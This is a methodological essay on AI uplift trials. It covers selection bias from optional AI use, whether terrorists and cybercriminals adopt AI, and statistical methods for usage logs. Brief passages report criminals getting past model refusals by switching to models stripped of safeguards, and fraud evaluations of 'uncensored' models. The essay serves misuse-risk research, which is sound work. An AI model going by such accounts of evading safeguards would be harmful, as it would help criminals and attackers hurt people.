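In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks. METR published the results in February 2026.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
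| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the newer results is distinguishable from zero. METR also considers them unreliable because developers chose which tasks to submit, knowing that each one had about an even chance of being assigned to the group without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers declined to take part because they did not want to give up AI for half of their work. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

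Some of this began in the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he did not want to risk being assigned "no AI" on tasks that seemed important or daunting. He also left out large, open-ended tasks because they were harder to define, although AI might have sped them up more.

Randomisation can't correct this, because it applies only to tasks already on the list. Suppose AI would save a developer 10% of the time on 60 one-hour tasks and 50% on another 40, or 26% overall. If she withholds half of the tasks with large savings, a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 20%, which is accurate for the remaining 80 tasks but too low for her work as a whole. If she withholds all 40, it will find 10%.

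Here the selection makes AI look less useful than it is, because developers were avoiding working without it. A trial that mandates AI use instead gives people who dislike AI a reason to stay away. If they are right that it would do little for them, the volunteers will gain more than the general population would, and the trial will overstate the effect.

Choices made after the assignment cause a different kind of error. Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers abandon the slowest of these tasks, working without AI looks quicker than it is. That understates the benefit of AI even for the tasks that developers did submit.

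METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. That seems right, but it assumes AI would have saved a lot of time on the withheld tasks. Developers withheld them because of what they *expected* AI to do, and the first trial found those expectations badly wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis from March 2026, tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers. It raised the overall estimate from a 6% speedup to 20%, but its author chose assumptions that would favour a high figure. The data are too weak to narrow that range much, and METR is redesigning the study.

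### A target set from above

Employers can put far more pressure on people to use AI than researchers can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told the engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer got accepted per month.

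He and colleagues call this a mandate, but the email set a target for output. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so in practice the company encouraged AI use more than it required it. Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 113 had no recorded use of the two main AI tools, although some of them may have left before the tools arrived.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. This increase alone doesn't show how much AI contributed. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been badly misleading, because early adopters were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used the tools, by nearly two standard deviations. The Hack The Box figures cannot rule out a similar prior difference.

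The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use had not changed in the same month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as they used the tools more. At the level of use in April 2026, the main estimate is 1.46 times the developer's earlier output, less than the doubling in the raw figures. That estimate is uncertain, because estimates of the average effect of adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the growth with use could partly reflect productive developers using AI more.

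A public target also gives people a reason to inflate their numbers, for example by splitting one change into several pull requests. He and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it. Output barely changed when the target was announced, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. This is good evidence that people produced more code, but the researchers could not measure how valuable the code was.

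The target also did not capture a decline in human review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed at all fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of this work. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but these figures would not show slower damage.

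The study also cannot isolate the effect of the target. Everyone received it on the same day, so its effect cannot be separated from other changes across the company, including the arrival of better models. Because developers decided when to adopt AI, the estimates describe people who were willing to start, at a company with no limits on AI spending and a lot of new code. In its older code, the gain was only about 12% and not statistically significant. To learn what reluctant developers would have gained, the company would have needed to require some of them, chosen at random, to start earlier than others.

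## Whether hostile actors would use the model

Terrorists and fraudsters choose their own tools, and some will prefer to work without AI. OpenAI gave this as a reason for leaving AI use optional in its 2024 trial. To predict the harm that would follow a model's release, researchers need to know how the model affects the people who would choose to use it. Mandating use adds the effect on people who never would, so the result reflects a level of use that won't occur after release.

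The strength of this argument depends on how attackers behave. They might distrust a model's answers, worry about leaving a record, give up when the model refuses, or already have methods that work.

### Reasons to expect little use

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones. Terrorist groups have been quick to take up new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but their weapons have mostly stayed simple. Al-Qa'ida invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s, but has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability. Presidents and prime ministers warned of cyberterrorism while attackers were using knives and vehicles, and nobody can confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack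 to a terrorist organisation.

Terrorists also have reasons to be wary of AI in particular. Models make things up, and using one may alert the authorities or leave them evidence. Supporters of a religious movement may think less of a group that relies on a machine. Glazzard and colleagues cite unpublished work by the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, who observed that jihadis appeared not to be using generative AI and attributed this to a lack of operational need. But Glazzard and colleagues accept that language models are cheap, widespread and easy to use, which they say are among the qualities that attract terrorists to a technology.

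Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, reach a similar view of cybercrime from much more data. They searched a collection of underground forum posts for AI-related terms and found 97,895 threads begun between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions. They found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it was helping beginners commit crimes.

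Beginners mostly did better with ready-made scripts, which other criminals sell or give away, than with AI-written code they couldn't repair. Experienced programmers found the models useful mainly for ordinary programming, often in their legitimate jobs. From late 2024, many forum users complained that safeguards had become harder to get past. Chatbots also don't give newcomers to hacking the company and standing they value in learning from other hackers.

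Ready-made scripts are popular, so a novice criminal's real alternative to AI may be a working tool from a forum. If so, a trial that gives the control group only a search engine will overstate what AI adds.

Hughes and colleagues call laboratory experiments in misusing models "a poor guide to actual adoption pathways". They were referring to security researchers' demonstrations, but the criticism applies equally to a trial that requires every participant to use the model.

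Their own evidence has gaps, though. A language model sorted only 2.7% of the threads into categories about AI-assisted coding or hacking, but that isn't an adoption rate because search terms such as "model" and "prompt" probably caught many unrelated threads. Forums also tend to miss people who succeed quietly. Hughes and colleagues accept that effective users may have less reason to post, but argue that real gains would still have shown up because criminals who sell tools and services would want to advertise them. That is a fair reply about sellers, but it doesn't cover someone planning an attack, who has no reason to advertise.

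### What the logs of AI-using criminals contain

Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, collected prompt histories and related files from attackers' computers. The attackers had exposed the computers online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) reports that the attackers used AI heavily and that their results depended largely on the skill they already had.

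One person with little understanding of programming got a model to build a basic attack tool, then struggled to improve it as the model became less cooperative. Another knew the bulk email business well but was a weak programmer, and left almost all the engineering to AI. The system ran, but it produced implausible statistics, and the AI spent much of its time repairing its own earlier work. A third, whom Talos judged a junior-to-intermediate security tester, had a model carry out more than 500 actions on a computer. One of the tools it built tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login. More skilled users did far better, and some ran organised searches for unknown software flaws.

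Refusals did not stop most of these people for long. One gave up on a model that kept refusing and switched to one without safeguards. This seems to contradict the frustration on the forums. The difference may be that the logs are more recent, but there is also a selection effect, because someone who gives up after two refusals leaves very little evidence.

Someone who never uses AI leaves no prompts, so everyone in a collection of prompt logs is an AI user. The logs can show that some criminals use AI persistently and what they ask for, but not what share of criminals use it. They also come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and more careful users may be more capable. With no control group, we can't tell what the same people would have managed without AI. Cisco also sells security products, and Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present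 small experiments by criminals as a major trend.

AI companies' threat reports have similar problems. A company can see only its own customers, can report only the misuse it detects, and generally doesn't publish the underlying data. In one report that Hughes and colleagues discuss, Anthropic described cyber-espionage groups using its coding assistant to run common, freely available tools on a larger scale, without inventing new methods. A published rebuttal suggested that many of these attempts failed. So even well-resourced users may adopt AI for gains that are modest or don't materialise.

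A market for criminal AI services existed early on. In *Malla*, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied 212 of them, all built on eight underlying models or services. But a market is weak evidence of useful adoption. Most of the talk about such products on the forums was requests for free access, speculation, and complaints that the code didn't work. The apparent developers of one well-publicised product shut it down and admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot.

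The UK AI Security Institute has tested how useful a model would be to a fraudster who did try one. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models sequences of 12 prompts about romance scams, impersonating company executives and identity theft. An automated grader scored each reply from 1 to 6 for how directly a criminal could use it. Of the 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, which meant a refusal or generic information, and 5.6% scored 4 or more, which meant the material was ready to use. That share was 22.5% for two "uncensored" models, which had been further trained to remove their safeguards.

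According to the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful to fraudsters, so safeguards mattered more than capability. A fraudster who tries a well-protected model and then returns to his old methods may therefore be making a good decision. That would support making AI use optional, at least in a study of a well-protected model. But the researchers fixed their prompts in advance, whereas a persistent criminal would adapt them to the model's replies. They also tested only text, although images, audio and video may be more useful for fraud.

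Cybercrime is an imperfect guide to biology. A cybercriminal can run a script and often find out within minutes whether it works, so people learn quickly whether AI is worth using. In a laboratory, it may take weeks to discover that advice was bad. Biology also has no obvious equivalent of the ready-made tools that make AI less attractive to novice hackers, which could make a model more valuable to a biological attacker. There is almost no direct evidence. The Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats* (2025) cites a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years involved biological weapons. That is far too few to estimate whether such attackers would use AI, and most of them took place long before chatbots existed.

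### A terrorist group that organised its use

The best evidence that terrorists will use AI comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She found that both of the group's main factions used AI for planning, security, help with weapons and reviewing past missions, and had adopted it much faster and more systematically than earlier analysis suggested. Her study came out in July 2026, two months after the article that cited Hegghammer.

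The former members described an organised effort. Juelich told the news agency AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the group had set up dedicated AI units and training. One interviewee recalled foreign trainers gathering senior people and demonstrating a chatbot with a projector. ADF Magazine names ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, all ordinary commercial products, among the tools.

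In an organisation, a member may use a model because a commander has arranged training, and colleagues can pass on what works. A trial that trains its participants and urges them to use the model imitates such a group better than one that leaves each volunteer to decide alone. This weakens the claim that requiring or encouraging AI use is unrealistic.

Distrust didn't have the expected effect either. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), one former fighter gave accuracy as the reason for using AI: "Trial and error can kill you." Someone doing dangerous work has a stronger reason to look for good advice than a volunteer in a trial, for whom a wrong answer may only be an inconvenience. But the danger should also make him wary of a model that invents things.

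The study covers only 27 former members of one group, who don't represent terrorists in general and may exaggerate or misremember. Their accounts concern conventional weapons and don't establish that AI made the attacks more successful. How capable the models were is also unclear, because sources disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. If the earlier dates are right, the group was building units around models much weaker than today's.

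### Volunteers have different reasons for not using AI

The main attraction of optional use is realism, but a volunteer's choice shows what an attacker would do only if the two face similar pressures. In the Active Site trial, nearly everyone with access used a model, and those who used it little were probably unfamiliar with it or disappointed by it. Distrust of the answers was the only one of an attacker's reasons for avoiding AI that clearly applied to the participants. They had less reason to expect refusals because the safety filters were off, and they did not have to fear that a saved conversation would be used as evidence in court.

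Making AI use optional therefore didn't reproduce how hostile actors would behave, which is the supposed reason for making it optional. The trial had far too many AI users if most terrorists avoid AI out of fear or habit, and too many casual ones if terrorists are more determined than paid volunteers. These errors would bias the result in opposite directions, and there's no reason to expect them to cancel out.

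The need for secrecy could also push an attacker toward or away from using a model. It makes a commercial chatbot risky, because the company may keep records and report what it sees, but it also rules out most human help. Someone with a criminal purpose who gets stuck can't ask a supervisor, as a student would, without worrying about what the supervisor will think. For a person working alone, a model may be the only source of advice available at every step. The Boko Haram factions used AI even though they had experienced fighters and foreign trainers to ask.

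Requiring volunteers to use a model can help researchers estimate the effect of use, though it doesn't imitate an attacker any better than letting them choose. Researchers can then combine that estimate with a separate one of how many attackers would use the model. The second estimate will be a rough guess, but it will be about attackers rather than volunteers.

### One hundred would-be attackers

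Suppose 100 people will each attempt an attack. Each has a 1% chance of success without the model and a 3% chance with it. Assume for now that the people who use the model are as able as the rest. If 20 of them use it, the expected number of successes is 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.03 = 1.4.

| Share who use the model | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 63% |
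| 20% | 1.4 | 76% |
| 80% | 2.6 | 93% |
| All | 3.0 | 95% |

If 20% of hostile actors use the model and it triples their chance of success from 1% to 3%, the average chance across all actors rises only to 1.4%. An optional-use trial with the same take-up would need about 11,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 770 if everyone used the model. An optional-use trial of ordinary size would almost certainly report no significant effect.

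Low adoption reduces the expected harm in proportion, but the harm can still be large if each success does enough damage. An expected 0.4 extra scams that each cost the victim £1,000 would be a small loss, but an expected 0.4 extra attacks that could each kill thousands would justify a good deal of precaution, even though four out of five attackers ignored the model.

Which 20 people use the model also matters. Suppose they are the most capable of the 100, with a 3% chance of success unaided, while the other 80 have a 0.5% chance. Without the model, the group's expected number of successes is still 1.0. If the model triples the users' chances, the total rises to 2.2 instead of 1.4. If the users are the least capable, with an unaided chance of 0.2%, the total rises only to about 1.1. The forums and the Talos logs both suggest that skilled people get more out of AI, which makes the first case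 more worrying than the average implies.

The example also assumes that the number of attackers stays at 100. People who would otherwise have thought the task hopeless might attempt it if they had a model. Twenty more attackers, all using the model, would add another 0.6 expected successes. No uplift trial can measure how many more people would try, whether AI use is optional or mandated, because the researchers recruit the participants and assign them the task.

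Analysts should also avoid discounting for non-use twice. In the earlier example, the effect on users was 20 points and the effect of access was 12 points. If 20% of attackers would use the model, and they would gain as much as the trial's users did, the effect on attackers as a whole is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. Applying the 20% to the 12-point result would give 2.4 points, which is too low because that result already allows for the volunteers who didn't use the model.

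### Adoption can change after release

A trial measures adoption over a few hours or weeks, but a model may remain available for years. In the table, raising adoption from 20% to 80% adds 1.2 expected successes even though the model does not improve.

Violent groups have changed their methods before. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes terrorists as adapting technology more than inventing it. The Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop a member into Punjab in 2023, and videos of members training for this surfaced two years later. This fits the view of Glazzard and colleagues that terrorists wait until a technology is cheap and easy to use, though they need not wait long for a chatbot to meet those conditions.

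*Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, a July 2026 article from the German broadcaster DW, reports that researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found supporters of extremist groups already exchanging prompts and sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Discussion of this kind overstates serious use, since most supporters never attack anyone. Mentions of Anthropic's Claude on the cybercrime forums rose rapidly in early 2026, though people who mention a model don't necessarily use it.

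The possibility of later adoption matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add safeguards or close accounts once it notices misuse, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. An evaluator who approves an open-weight release because few attackers currently use AI is therefore also assuming that few will start later. Fear of being logged is one of the main reasons to expect attackers to avoid AI, and running a model privately removes that fear.

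Open-weight models have had drawbacks for criminals too. The forum users whom Hughes and colleagues studied found that these models were slower and less capable, and needed expensive hardware. Those drawbacks may deter a casual fraudster, but they are less of an obstacle for an organised group, and they shrink as open models improve.

### Novices or experts

An estimate of adoption among novices, however accurate, could cover the wrong people. Someone with relevant training knows what to ask and can recognise bad advice, so experts are likely to benefit from a new model before novices do. If a company adds safeguards only after novices begin to succeed, the model may already have been helping more capable people. Past attackers often had relevant training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, recruited scientists, and the FBI's suspect in the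 2001 anthrax letters was an American government researcher.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) quantifies this for lone attackers and very small groups trying to start an epidemic. He chose them partly because they are among the least able attackers today, so AI has more room to change what they can do. His model compares current conditions with a hypothetical AI system that enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus like influenza and also helps with planning.

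| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make it with the AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a year, now | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try in a year, with the AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

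Multiplying down each column gives the expected number of people per year who would try and have the skill to succeed. At present this is 0.009 for the biologists and 0.008 for everyone else, so the biologists account for about half the total despite being less than 0.1% of the population. With the AI, the figures become 0.018 and 0.172, and the biologists' share falls to about a tenth. These figures exclude the chance that someone stops the attempt or that the virus fails to spread. With those included, Righetti estimates that the annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13% for the second figure. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave lower estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

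So the novices matter more *if* AI can raise their success rate by close to 10 points, and the Active Site trial did not find an increase that large for the models of mid-2025. But a sound trial of novices could miss a substantial increase in danger. If a model doubled the biologists' success rate and did nothing for anyone else, the expected number of capable attackers would rise by about half, from 0.017 to 0.026 a year, while a trial of novices would correctly find no effect. These numbers depend heavily on Righetti's guesses about who would try, and he treats his scenario as only part of the total biological risk because it excludes larger groups like Aum Shinrikyo.

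Judging by the criminal logs, "novice" and "expert" also seem too crude as categories. The bulk emailer Cisco Talos described was experienced in his trade but weak at programming, and AI greatly extended his reach by supplying much of the skill he lacked. The equivalent in biology might be someone with a degree and some laboratory experience but no training in the techniques an attack would need. There are far more such people than specialists, and they are better than beginners at spotting a wrong answer. The Active Site trial recruited only novices, so it could not measure how much a model would help people with this intermediate level of skill.

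## How to analyse usage logs

When participants can choose how much to use AI, some will use the model all day and others hardly at all. Comparing heavy users with light users in the usage logs can easily give the wrong direction for the model's effect, because participants often decide how much to use it based on how their work is going.

### What a log contains

In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues put monitoring software on the study computers to record which applications participants had open and for how long. They also saved the conversations with the models, wrote scripts to count the prompts, and kept the laboratory notebooks.

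All usage logs have gaps. The platform in the Scale AI study recorded every query except those to Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a long report, so Zhang and colleagues asked participants to submit those reports. Participants used Deep Research on 37.5% of the tasks in the AI condition, and the automatic log alone would have been incomplete for all of these. Logs from a study laptop also can't include questions that participants type into their own phones.

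Researchers can turn these records into several measures of use, and each has its own weakness.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | At least one prompt | One idle question counts as much as a thousand |
| Active days | Days with at least one prompt | Ignores how much happened on each day |
| Prompts | Messages the participant sent | A skilled user may need fewer |
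| Tokens | Length of the text processed | A wordy model or one long document inflates it |
| Uploads | Images and files sent to the model | Some products leave them out of the record |
| Use by stage | Whether the person consulted a model at each step | Somebody has to work out which step each prompt concerned |
| Advice followed | Whether the person did what the model recommended | The person might have done it anyway |

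The first five take little work because a script can count them. The last two take much more work but are more informative about whether the model could have helped. In a long task, a participant may send hundreds of prompts while planning and none when the experiment fails, which a total would not show.

To measure whether people followed advice, researchers need to know what the participant intended before asking, what the model recommended, and what the participant then did. The Scale AI study collected part of this by asking participants for a best guess and a confidence rating every 30 minutes. If a participant's answer changes from B to D just after a model recommends D, that is better evidence of influence than a final answer of D alone. Researchers need to record actions as well as answers, since many people in the Active Site trial requested the right pieces of DNA and then used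 the wrong ones. They should count right and wrong advice separately, because ignoring wrong advice is a success.

Researchers should choose the measures and cut-offs before they see the results. Seven measures with three cut-offs each give 21 possible comparisons. If use made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about two in three. The measures overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Hong and colleagues planned most of their subgroup analyses before they learned who was in which group, but not the analyses of how heavily participants used AI and YouTube.

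### Take-up depends on the threshold

A single figure for take-up depends on how researchers define use. The Scale AI study shows how much the definition matters.

| What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|
| Using a model for research | 93.5% of participants |
| Asking for a direct answer | 80.5% of participants |
| Asking for ideas | 61.0% of participants |
| Using Deep Research | 37.5% of tasks |
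| Using Claude Opus 4, which arrived halfway through | 11% of participants |

Usage logs can support several reasonable measures of how many people used a model, but these measures aren't interchangeable in a calculation. In the Active Site trial, dividing the effect of access on success at growing cells by the 97% who ever used a model gives 14.0 points, while dividing by the 60% who uploaded an image gives 22.7. Only the first division makes sense, because people who never sent an image could still have gained from using text alone.

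### Why heavy users can look worse off

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group, half of them strong and half weak. The strong participants use the model lightly because they need little help, while the weak ones use it heavily.

| | Success unaided | Success with access | Gain | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 70% | +10 points | Light |
| Weak | 10% | 30% | +20 points | Heavy |
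| Whole group | 35% | 50% | +15 points | Mixed |

The model raised the success rate of light users from 60% to 70% and that of heavy users from 10% to 30%. An analyst who has only the AI group's logs and results sees only the final rates, so heavy use appears to lower the success rate by 40 points. As with the hacking teams that brought their own agents, the gap includes a difference that was there already, in this case 50 points.

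In this example, we cannot solve the problem by comparing people of equal ability, because no strong participant used the model heavily. A real trial would have a few strong participants who did, but they would be unusual. A strong participant who suddenly sends a hundred prompts has probably run into trouble that an ability test could not predict.

The table also doesn't prove that heavy use is better. The weak participants may have gained more because they had more room to improve, and the strong ones might have gained nothing from sending many more prompts.

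### The patients who took their placebo

Selection can also make heavy use look *better* than it is. The standard example is the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of several drugs in men who had survived a heart attack. One drug, clofibrate, did not reduce deaths. In 1980 the trial's researchers looked at whether it had helped the patients who took it properly. James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the share who died within five years.

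| | Took at least 80% of their pills | Took less |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

In the top row, men who took their clofibrate faithfully had nearly ten fewer deaths per hundred than men who didn't. This gap isn't evidence that the drug saved lives, because it was even larger among men taking a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient. The men who took their pills faithfully must have differed from the others in some way that affected their survival. The researchers adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, and the gap barely changed.

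The James Lind Library gives overall mortality in this trial as 18.2% on clofibrate and 19.4% on placebo, but *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) gives 20.0% and 20.9%. According to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, about a third of each group took less than 80% of their pills. Weighting the table's figures by those proportions gives 18.2% and 19.4%, so the James Lind Library's figures probably cover only patients with adherence records. Both sets of figures show little difference between clofibrate and placebo.

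Later trials found the same pattern. In a trial of aspirin after heart attacks, 5.1% of the patients who reliably took their placebo died, compared with 22.0% of those who didn't. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study in which people who took their placebo faithfully also had fewer road and workplace accidents. A placebo can't prevent accidents, but careful people may be more likely both to take their pills and to drive safely. Illness may also explain part of the difference in deaths, since patients who are getting worse may stop taking their pills.

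An uplift study has participants who resemble both kinds of patient. Heavy AI use can look helpful because conscientious participants use it more, or harmful because struggling participants do. Researchers can't tell from a count of prompts which effect is stronger.

Uplift studies also have no dummy model with which to measure selection into heavy use directly. A partial substitute is to test whether late use predicts early success. Prompts from the last month of a trial cannot have changed the results of a task that everyone finished in the first week, so if late use predicts success on that task, heavy and light users already differed at the start.

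### Tokens and success in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether people who used the models more were more likely to succeed at growing cells. They report an odds ratio of 1.39 for average tokens per session (95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), meaning that each additional standard deviation of use went with 1.39 times the odds of success. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Image uploads had an odds ratio of 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52).

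Neither result is statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues go too far in concluding that the data argue against a simple relationship in which more use brings more success. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells. Starting from that rate, an odds ratio of 0.71, the low end of the interval, would lower a heavier user's chance to 61%, and one of 2.73, the high end, would raise it to 86%, so the interval includes both moderate harm and a large benefit.

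The analysis could have reliably detected only a very strong association. Judging by the width of the interval, the true odds ratio would have needed to be about 2.6 to give an 80% chance of a significant result. Non-verbal reasoning, one of the clearest predictors of success in the trial, had an odds ratio of 1.91.

Selection would have remained a problem even with a narrower interval. Within the AI group, the odds ratio for reasoning was 1.84. Adjusting for reasoning would put the odds ratio for tokens at about 1.7 if weaker reasoners tended to use the models more (a correlation of −0.3), or about 1.2 if stronger reasoners did (a correlation of +0.3). These are rough calculations, and reasoning is only one of many traits that could matter.

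The measure fits the question badly because it averages tokens over the whole trial and all five tasks, while the outcome concerns only one task. Participants who succeeded at growing cells could also start the virus task, which gave them a new reason to prompt. Some of the association could therefore exist because success led to more use. The finding neither shows nor rules out a benefit from heavier use.

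### Using the random assignment

Researchers assign access at random, so it is unrelated to participants' ability or diligence. Statisticians call such a source of variation in use an instrument. In an instrumental-variable analysis, researchers estimate the effect of AI use from only the difference in use that the assignment produced, rather than from differences that participants chose.

This division gives the complier effect when use is yes-or-no, and a gain per unit when use is measured as an amount. Suppose the strong participants in the example, who were the light users, sent 20 prompts each, and the weak participants sent 100, for an average of 60. Access raised success by 15 points, or 0.25 points per prompt. That figure is an average of the strong participants' gain of 0.5 points per prompt and the weak participants' gain of 0.2, weighted by the number of prompts each group sent.

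This analysis still relies on the exclusion restriction, but it doesn't require heavy and light users to be alike. The estimate is an average over the prompts people chose to send, so it doesn't predict what further prompts would add. If the strong participants stopped at 20 prompts because they had learned what they needed, another 80 might add nothing, even though multiplying 0.25 by 80 would suggest that they could reach a 90% success rate.

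Setting a threshold for "real use" makes the method overstate the effect if light use also helps, because the calculation attributes the light users' gains to the heavy users. In this example, counting only people who sent more than 50 prompts as users gives an estimate of 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30 points, although no one gained more than 20. Light use probably does help, since one good answer can save a week's work.

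### Comparing people who would use the model alike

Another approach, called principal stratification, is to group participants by how they would use the model if they had it. Comparing heavy users in the AI group with control participants who would have been heavy users gives the effect of access on heavy users. However, nobody knows which control participants those are.

Researchers can predict whether a participant is strong or weak from information they collect before randomisation. For example, a short test might correctly classify 80% of the strong participants and 80% of the weak ones. The researchers would then label everyone in both randomised groups by test result and compare the groups within each label.

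| Label from the test | Control group | AI group | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely heavy user | 20% | 38% | +18 points |
| Likely light user | 50% | 62% | +12 points |

Heavy users now correctly appear to gain more. Because the test makes mistakes, each labelled group includes some users of the other type, which pulls the two estimated effects closer together. Researchers who know the error rate can correct for this and recover the true gains of 20 and 10 points, as long as the effect of access depends on the type of user and not on the test result itself. They still learn only how access affects each type of user, not what would happen if a light user became a heavy one.

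Hong and colleagues also tested whether the effect of AI access on success at growing cells varied with reasoning ability, biology experience or earlier experience with AI. None of the differences was significant. The estimated benefit of access was smaller for participants with more AI experience, with the odds ratio multiplied by 0.57 for each additional standard deviation, but the interval (0.28 to 1.16) includes 1, the value for no difference. The comparison by reasoning ability is further weakened because participants took that test only at the end of the trial, so those who left early have no score.

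Researchers who don't trust any prediction can calculate bounds instead. In the example, 35 of the 100 control participants succeeded, and about 50 of the 100 would have been heavy users. Those 50 could account for anywhere from none to all of the 35 successes, so their unaided success rate is between 0% and 70%. Heavy users with access succeeded 30% of the time. The effect of access on them is therefore between −40 and +30 percentage points.

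That range is nearly useless, but plausible assumptions narrow it. If would-be heavy users were no more able than the rest, their unaided rate was at most 35%, and the range becomes −5 to +30. If access lowered neither type's success rate, the range is 0 to +30. These ranges ignore sampling error, which would widen them all. Bounds let readers see which assumption narrowed the range and reject it if they disagree.

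### Use that changes over time

In a long trial, people change how they use the model in response to their results. Someone whose cells die on Monday may send 40 prompts on Tuesday. Being stuck is a reason for heavy use and a sign of likely failure, so the analysis has to adjust for it. But being stuck may also result from bad advice from the model the week before. In that case, an ordinary regression that adjusts for it would leave part of the harm from earlier use out of the estimate.

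Weighting is the usual solution. At each session, researchers estimate how likely each person was, given their history, to use the model as much as they did. The researchers then give more weight to people whose use was unlikely.

| | Heavy users | Their success | Light users | Their success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 60 | 30% | 20 | 20% |
| Not stuck | 30 | 80% | 90 | 70% |

In both rows, the success rate is 10 percentage points higher for heavy users than for light users. But overall, 47% of heavy users succeed, compared with 61% of light users, because most heavy users were stuck. Three-quarters of the stuck participants used the model heavily, so each stuck heavy user gets a weight of 4/3. Only a quarter of the other participants used it heavily, so each of those heavy users gets a weight of 4. The weighted heavy users represent 80 stuck participants and 120 others, the same mix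 as the whole group, and their success rate is 60%. The light users' rate, weighted in the same way, is 50%, which restores the 10-point difference. In a real trial, researchers repeat this weighting for every session and multiply each person's weights together.

The method depends on having measured everything that influences both use and success. It also requires that some people in every situation use the model heavily and others lightly, and that the estimated probabilities are about right.

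Murray and Hernán tested adjustment for adherence on the men assigned a placebo in the Coronary Drug Project, for whom taking the pills presumably had no effect on deaths. Their 2016 reanalysis reduced the gap in deaths between men who took their pills and men who didn't from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5 (95% interval −2.1 to 7.0). Their 2018 paper allowed for changes in pill-taking and health at each four-monthly visit, and its main estimate of the gap was 0.01 points. They conclude that researchers can adjust for adherence when they have rich enough data. In 2009, by contrast, the James Lind Library said that there was no established method for doing so.

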